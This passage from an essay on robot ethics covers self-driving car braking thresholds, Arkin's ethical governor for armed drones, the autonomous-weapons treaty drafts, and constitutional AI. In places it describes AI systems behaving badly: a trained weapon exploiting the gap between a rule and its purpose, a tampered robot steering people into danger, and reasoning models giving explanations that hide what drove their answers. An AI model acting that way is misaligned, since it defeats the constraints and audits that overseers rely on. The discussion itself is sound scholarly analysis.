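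Sensing was only part of the failure. According to LaCroix, the software made no allowance for jaywalkers. Bartneck had read that it looked for people only near crossings and similar places. A better camera would not have fixed this, because somebody had decided, or failed to notice, that the car would treat pedestrians as obeying the rules of the road. Welsh at first responded, apparently as a joke, that the pedestrian had assumed the risk and deserved to die. He immediately called this harsh and said the software's assumption was unrealistic, though he added that he would have no sympathy for someone who crossed at a blind bend. His true-or-false question, "Did the agent assume risk?", is too crude here. A person who crosses a dark road accepts some danger from careless drivers, but she can hardly accept the danger of software that ignores jaywalkers if she doesn't know it exists.

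The car also had to act before it had identified an object with certainty. Welsh called the choice of a braking threshold a "tuning problem". Keeling sets out the standard theory of decisions under risk, which shows what the threshold depends on. For each possible action, the car multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then chooses the action with the highest total. Suppose that hitting a person has a value of −1,000 and that braking hard, which may injure passengers or cause a crash behind, has a value of −5. If the probability that the object is a person is *p*, driving on has an expected value of −1,000*p*, so the car should brake when *p* exceeds 0.5%. If the designers set the value of braking hard at −50 instead, the car should drive on until *p* reaches 5%.

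Better sensors would improve the estimate of *p*, but neither they nor the road rules would supply the −1,000 or the −5. Welsh is right that human drivers agree about what to do when a pedestrian is clearly visible. But they have never had to agree on how many needless stops one life is worth, because they brake by instinct and nobody asks them for a number.

Welsh also described diminishing returns in programming a car. The first 20% of the code handles 80% of traffic situations, and another round handles 80% of what is left. At that rate, 20% of situations remain after one round, 4% after two and 0.8% after three. The remaining situations include rare ones such as a driver coming the wrong way up an expressway. A household robot can refer its rare cases to the family, but a car at speed has no time to ask anyone, so its designers must deal with such cases before they sell it.

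### Local settings and unjust laws

Welsh treats moral disagreement between places as a matter of localization, the routine work of adapting software to a country. A customer in Saudi Arabia who installs a database can choose an Arabic interface, and Welsh imagines that a robot's buyer could likewise tick a box for Muslim rules. Robots everywhere would share core prohibitions on murder, theft, rape and kidnapping. National law would come next, since brothels, for example, are legal in New Zealand but illegal in most of America. Household customs would follow, so a robot would cook pork for Welsh but not for a rabbi.

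This works well for food, where the people who live under a rule have mostly chosen it, but badly when the local rule wrongs somebody. The United States' Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required citizens to help capture people who had escaped from slavery if a marshal called on them. A robot that did whatever the local court would uphold would have helped capture them. Welsh's universal core forbids kidnapping, but the courts of the time did not regard the capture as kidnapping.

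Wright partly answers this. She puts law first because people are moral equals, so no one may impose a private opinion on others when their rights are in dispute. A legislature or court has to settle the matter, and places may settle it differently, as American states do when an injured person was partly to blame for an accident. But every settlement must respect equal freedom under laws everyone could consent to, which rules out the Act of 1850 because no slave could consent to it. Wright would also reject a car whose ethics were adapted to local popular taste, because many players of the Moral Machine preferred to spare people of higher status.

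Somebody still has to judge whether a law passes this test. Wright, following Kant, holds that people do serious wrong when they replace public authority with their own judgement in a disputed case, and a robot's manufacturer has no better claim to do so than anyone else. *An Introduction To Ethics In Robotics And AI* says that a morally intelligent robot could in theory refuse an owner who wants to use it to do wrong. To refuse a government, the robot would need some principle that ranks above local law. Fairness, the first of Welsh's tiers, could be that principle, but then the magistrates' court would no longer make the final decision. A manufacturer could also decline to sell robots where the law is monstrous, which leaves the decision with people.

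### Whether a safe robot is enough

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, reject the assumption behind all of this, that robots should reason about morality. Lawnmowers have guards over their blades and lift doors have sensors, and nobody thinks either machine needs a conscience. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home must be trained to be safe with the residents, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, helps with life-and-death decisions, but the human operator makes them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, and would call good robots simply "safe".

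Welsh could reply that, under his broad definition, an action is moral whenever its opposite would be wrong, so a robot that stacks dishes already makes moral decisions, even if its manufacturer doesn't call them moral. He even agreed with Bartneck that robots on car assembly lines do something moral when they put the right screw in the right hole. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins regard this kind of conclusion as absurd, arguing that if every machine capable of harm needed moral reasoning, a kettle would need it too.

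The two sides disagree partly because they use words differently. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins define moral reasoning as something that goes beyond safety. In a joint response, Fossa, Neely and colleagues (2019) count a machine as an artificial moral agent if its designers built it to avoid unethical consequences, even if it has no explicit ethics. Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* gives the example of a cash machine, which is programmed to pay out the right amount. Welsh's assembly robot is in the same category as the cash machine. Under his definition, its actions can be right or wrong, but a fixed routine is enough to get them right, so the definition alone does not show that any robot needs to work out its duties.

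The better argument for Welsh is that people expect more from a robot than safety. A postal robot that never bumped into anyone would be safe, but it would still walk past a drowning toddler. Ordinary jobs can also become contentious without warning. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether a robot should bring an elderly man his fourth glass of wine, and they argue that because the question is difficult, robots should be kept out of such decisions. But a robot that fetches drinks must either bring the glass or not, so its designers will have made that choice. They could write a separate instruction for each problem as it arose. A way of ranking duties becomes useful when those instructions begin to conflict, which is likely to happen much sooner with a general household robot than with one that only carries letters.

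## Written rules, learned rules and Arkin's ethical governor

Instead of writing so many separate instructions, designers could train a robot to find the pattern in examples. Welsh writes his rules by hand but has no objection in principle to training. He told Bartneck that a manufacturer could either program or train a robot to obey local law, and he described a "little neural net" that would classify acts as right or wrong. He would take responsibility for the network as he would for his code.

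Bartneck replied that people use machine learning so that a machine can handle new situations. Its programmer cannot know what it will do, and may disclaim responsibility for that reason. Welsh expected manufacturers to insure against the liability, as carmakers were already doing. Insurance would compensate the victim, but somebody would still have to decide whether releasing the machine had been reckless.

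### Who sets the rules

Welsh (2019), in *Regulating Lethal and Harmful Autonomy*, addresses this problem for weapons. He divides targeting into three functions: defining the kinds of object to attack, selecting particular objects of those kinds, and engaging them with force. He distinguishes rule-following systems, which apply targeting rules that people have approved, from rule-initiating systems, which set their own rules and might even choose goals hostile to humans.

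A weapon that learns may or may not count as rule-following. Welsh imagines a "strategic AI" that drafts the rules of engagement for a stealthy drone. He counts it as rule-following if people can read and approve the rules before the drone takes off.

The line is harder to draw when the rule is written but the recognition is learned. Suppose an officer approves the rule "attack enemy tanks" and a neural network identifies the tanks. The weapon will attack whatever the network classifies as an enemy tank, which might include a tractor with a long pipe on its roof. The network's training therefore partly determines what the approved rule covers. Welsh wants the officer to understand the targeting policy before the weapon is activated, and he admits that this is a deep problem when nobody can interpret the machine learning system. In his 2018 review of *Army of None*, Welsh also wrote that Scharre's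 question of how anyone can test a learning system was unanswered.

### What AlphaGo shows

Welsh thinks engineers should be able to build a system that learns new tactics and still keeps to fixed constraints. His example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, found moves that no human had taught them without breaking the rules of Go.

Legal moves in Go are easy to compute. A player may not put a stone on an occupied point or immediately restore the previous position, and a computer can list every legal move from the board and the earlier moves. AlphaGo chose from that list, so learning could not lead it to make an illegal move.

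The law of war has no such list. Under the rule of proportionality, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Two competent commanders can agree on the facts and still disagree about what is excessive. The facts are also uncertain, unlike in Go, where both players can see the whole board.

A system trained to win will also exploit any gap between a written rule and its purpose. If the rule forbids firing when the sensors detect a civilian, the system might learn to fire before the sensors have gathered enough data to detect one. Go has no such gap, because a legal move is whatever the rules allow. The Go example supports Welsh's view that engineers can keep tactics and constraints separate, but they would still have to write the constraints.

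### How the ethical governor works

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had already designed a system with this separation. He named his ethical governor after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits. In the 2009 prototype, it worked like this:

1. The robot's controller proposes an action, such as firing a missile at a group of soldiers.
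2. The governor turns sensor readings and other intelligence into logical statements, such as "target is near a cultural landmark". The robot holds its fire if its certainty about the target is below a threshold set before the mission.
3. The governor checks the prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. If even one applies, it blocks the attack.
4. It then checks the obligations, which come from the rules of engagement. At least one must require the attack, because Arkin holds that a robot should never kill merely because it may.
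5. It estimates the expected harm. It searches for the combination of weapon and release point that destroys the target with the least other damage, then compares that damage with a limit based on the target's military importance.
6. If the attack passes every check, the governor permits it. Otherwise it suppresses the attack and reports the reason.

Arkin's group tried the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery. The controller proposed an attack, and the governor blocked it because attacking cultural property was prohibited. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor rejected release points that would damage either building and chose one that might kill the people in the taxi.

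It allowed this because a table set the acceptable damage for each level of military importance. The convoy rated 2 out of 5, and at that level the table permitted "low" collateral damage. The people who filled in the table had therefore made the proportionality judgement before the drone took off. Arkin's group said that the table's values were purely hypothetical, so the demonstration shows that software can apply such a table, but not whether anyone could fill one in properly.

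### The responsibility advisor

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a separate component, the responsibility advisor, that deals with the people in charge. (Alan Wagner later wrote the 2020 textbook with Welsh and others.) Before a mission, the operator logs in and gives the date of their last training. They choose a mission that a commander has approved, accept the obligations to use force one at a time, and review any prohibitions that have changed since that training. Finally, they type their name to accept responsibility.

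The advisor also manages overrides. One person can immediately stop the robot from firing, but it takes two people with separate codes to make it fire against the governor's decision. The system reports this second kind of override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that designers might do better to leave it out, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

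Arkin and his colleagues keep neural networks and similar learning methods out of the ethical components. They follow the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued that nobody can fairly blame an operator for a learning machine whose behaviour the operator cannot predict. One component may adjust the written constraints after experience, but only between missions, and the operator must see the changes first. Arkin is stricter about learning than Welsh, who would accept a trained classifier if its designer took responsibility for it.

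Arkin's group tested the advisor only lightly. An experimenter played an inexperienced user in two scenarios, and the software displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. The group left it to later experiments to test whether operators who click through these screens obey the law more often than those who don't.

### Filtering an action and choosing one

In the treaty paper, Welsh himself makes only two comparisons with Arkin. He says that some ideas in his drafts come from Arkin's responsibility advisor, and he classifies an "Arkin Drone" as a weapon that selects and engages targets but does not define them. The table goes further by comparing the two designs directly.

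| | Arkin's governor | Welsh's design |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Lethal force by military robots | Any act that could be right or wrong, including housework |
| Source of norms | Laws of war and rules of engagement | Local law and a hybrid moral theory |
| Conflicts | Prohibitions always defeat obligations | A tiered ranking decides between duties |
| Role of ethics | Checks an action that another component proposes | Selects the action |

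Arkin can use a filter because his robot always has a safe default. Holding its fire breaks no prohibition, so the prohibitions can never conflict. In the case of the toddler in the stream, doing nothing is not safe. A filter could stop the postal robot from pushing her in, but the robot would not enter the water to save her unless another component had proposed a rescue.

Even in war, holding fire can do harm. Welsh remarked in The Conversation in 2015 that armed agents must sometimes fire to defend human rights or cultural property. Inaction is an even worse default in medical care. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes how Shim and Arkin later adapted the governor to monitor conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. A veto is little help in these conversations if the caregiver has stopped listening.

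Engineers can check the filter more easily than Welsh's program. They can test whether it blocks every attack on a hospital without deciding which of the remaining actions is best. Welsh's program has to get the whole ranking right, and one missing fact could put the wrong action at the top.

Checking actions one at a time can also miss harm that adds up. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) criticises governors because they assess single actions or short plans and keep no running total. A drone could make ten strikes, each within its limit for civilian harm, and together they could do damage that nobody would have approved as a single plan. Welsh's ranking could have the same fault if it scored each decision separately.

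### Two drafts of a treaty

Welsh's 2019 paper turns some of Arkin's ideas into two partial drafts of a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the United Nations treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. Under both drafts, a weapon must keep time-stamped logs that let people audit its reasoning. A Responsible Officer must accept responsibility for the weapon's configuration, fitness for purpose and state of repair. The officer is accountable for what the weapon does until someone turns it off. Welsh says both requirements derive from Arkin's responsibility advisor, and he takes the phrase "auditable reasoning" from New Zealand's delegation.

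The drafts differ on when a person must be involved. Draft A, which is Welsh's interpretation of what campaigners want, requires an officer to confirm each attack after the weapon has selected a target. Draft B requires people to approve only the classes of target, and the weapon may then find and attack targets in those classes without further approval. Draft A would ban an Arkin Drone, which Draft B would permit. Both would ban rule-initiating weapons, which did not yet exist as far as Welsh knew.

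Draft A would ban an Arkin Drone, which is designed to obey the laws of war, but allow the Harpy, an Israeli missile that circles until it detects a radar and then dives on it. The Harpy selects and engages its targets alone, as the drone would, but has no ethical governor. Welsh exempted the Harpy and some other existing weapons to avoid banning those that states already use widely, so what the draft bans depends on what armies owned in 2019.

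Welsh thought Draft B more likely to win the consensus that the CCW needs, because it bans nothing that already exists. States have not progressed far enough in their talks to test this. Holland Michel (2026) describes a dozen years of talks as "a series of widening circles" in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*. By the halfway point of the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the conference ended without a specific mandate to negotiate a ban, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

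### Whether researchers should take part

In a 2015 article, Welsh explained why he worked on this subject. More than 2,400 AI and robotics researchers had signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, partly because they feared an arms race. Welsh refused to sign. He thought researchers should read the Australian Defence Force manual, find out which military duties a machine could perform, and study how to represent those duties in software, so that governments could base policy on experimental results.

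He also rejected the letter's worry that weapons would tarnish AI, pointing out that Alan Turing had worked for military intelligence at Bletchley Park. That history shows military work can produce useful civilian technology, but it is not evidence against the risk of an arms race, which might get worse if ethical software made the weapons more acceptable.

Welsh listed further objections that the letter had left out, and said researchers were well placed to tackle them. This is plausible for the objection that robots cannot tell civilians from soldiers, because engineers can measure error rates. But no experiment could settle another objection on the list, that robots should not make the decision to kill people, because its supporters would object even if the robot never made a mistake. This difference between technical and moral objections may also explain Welsh's complaint that Scharre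 was dismissive of moral decisions by AI. Welsh disclosed that such decisions were the subject of his own research.

### Bellaby on blame without control

Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, argues against letting weapons make ethical decisions, whether or not they are truly independent. A weapon bound by its programming is not a full moral agent, so people remain responsible for the harm it does. If the weapon learns, those people must accept blame and even punishment for acts they could neither control nor reasonably predict. A weapon with real autonomy could reflect on its own principles and reject them. It might then deserve blame itself, but an army could not rely on it.

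Welsh agrees with much of this. He does not hold robots responsible, and his ban on rule-initiating weapons addresses the machine that rejects its orders. For other weapons, he would reply that a Responsible Officer accepts the blame in advance and can refuse it for a system whose rules they don't understand. Bellaby argues that explicit rules would have to anticipate every situation in a war. Arkin's design reduces this burden, since the robot does not fire unless some rule requires it. But a situation nobody foresaw can still trigger an obligation to attack without triggering any prohibition.

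A signature also does not give the officer control. Commanders already answer for soldiers whose actions they cannot fully predict, but a soldier can refuse an unlawful order and can stand trial. With a machine, all the blame goes to people further from the act. Bellaby places most of it on senior commanders and policymakers, and regards the soldier who presses the launch button as causally insignificant. If that is right, a treaty should prevent governments from appointing a junior officer to sign, but neither of Welsh's drafts specifies a rank.

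### Winfield on tampering

Winfield has built robots of a kind he now doubts anyone should build. In the 2025 talk, he describes a "consequence engine", a simulator inside the robot that predicts the results of about 30 possible actions every half-second. It scores the danger of each result from 0 to 10, and the robot picks the action with the lowest total. In the experiments, a second robot played a person walking towards a hole, and the ethical robot moved across to block its path. When two robots playing people headed for danger at once, the ethical robot often kept switching between them, because it could change its decision every half-second. In one run it saved neither, though it could easily have saved one.

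Welsh's program could keep switching plans in the same way if it ranked two rescues nearly equally. It would need a rule for when to stop comparing options, or a small penalty for changing plans.

Winfield's main worry is tampering. In an earlier post, Winfield wrote that unscrupulous people might compromise a robot's ethics, and that this risk raised serious doubts about putting ethical decisions into driverless cars. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) argue that the danger is inherent in the technology, because a robot must be able to predict what will hurt people in order to protect them. If someone changed the consequence engine to pick the highest score instead of the lowest, the robot would steer people into the hole.

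Written rules help with part of this problem. An inspector who can read the code might notice that someone has reversed a comparison, and Welsh's logs would help investigators find out what happened. But readable code is also easier to sabotage, and an attacker could falsify the logs. Welsh could add that a hacked car is dangerous even if it has no ethics, since anyone who controls the steering can drive it into a crowd. Winfield's argument is strongest for robots that could otherwise do little harm.

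### Models trained on written principles

Since Welsh wrote his thesis, AI companies have combined written principles with learning on a large scale. Anthropic described one method, constitutional AI, in 2022. A language model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, and its developers then train it on the rewritten answers. The model also compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and these comparisons guide further training. Because the principles are in ordinary English, nobody has to translate words such as "harmful" into logic.

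OpenAI moved further away from detailed rules in October 2026, when *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the company's public guidance for its models around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI kept some firm boundaries but dropped much of its detailed advice on style. It reasons that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and it is exploring ways to teach them why the principles matter.

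Welsh thought that this kind of judgement, which the law expects of a reasonable person, would be very hard to reproduce in AI and would take decades. Machine learning has already achieved much of it. A language model can now give a sensible answer about the girl who asks a household robot for advice, or the old man who wants a fourth glass of wine, although nobody has written a rule for either case. Welsh's closed-world program can consider only the facts that someone has represented in it.

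But the model's judgement is hard to audit, because its fluent explanation of an answer may leave out what produced the answer. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that explanations from reasoning models often omitted a hint that had changed the answer. The logs that Welsh's treaty requires would be of little use if they recorded explanations of this kind.

Such models also don't fit neatly on either side of Welsh's line. They resemble rule-following systems because people write and approve their principles, but words such as "care" are so open that the model has to work out a rule for each case, which nobody has approved in advance. This may be acceptable in a household, because the family can correct the robot. But if a weapon's only instruction were to minimise harm, a Responsible Officer could not honestly claim to understand which targets it would attack.

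Some engineers are therefore returning to Arkin's arrangement and adding learning to it. *Mechanical Conscience* describes GRACE, an architecture that combines learned estimates of risk with explicit reasoning about obligations. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) proposes something similar for robots that handle objects, with a continuous estimate of ethical risk and a separate check against written rules. In a hospital, the learned part of such a system might estimate the risk that a cup of tea will scald a patient, while a written rule forbids the robot to hand over the tea if that risk is above a set limit. People would still have to choose the limit, but they could read it, argue about it and change it without retraining the robot.
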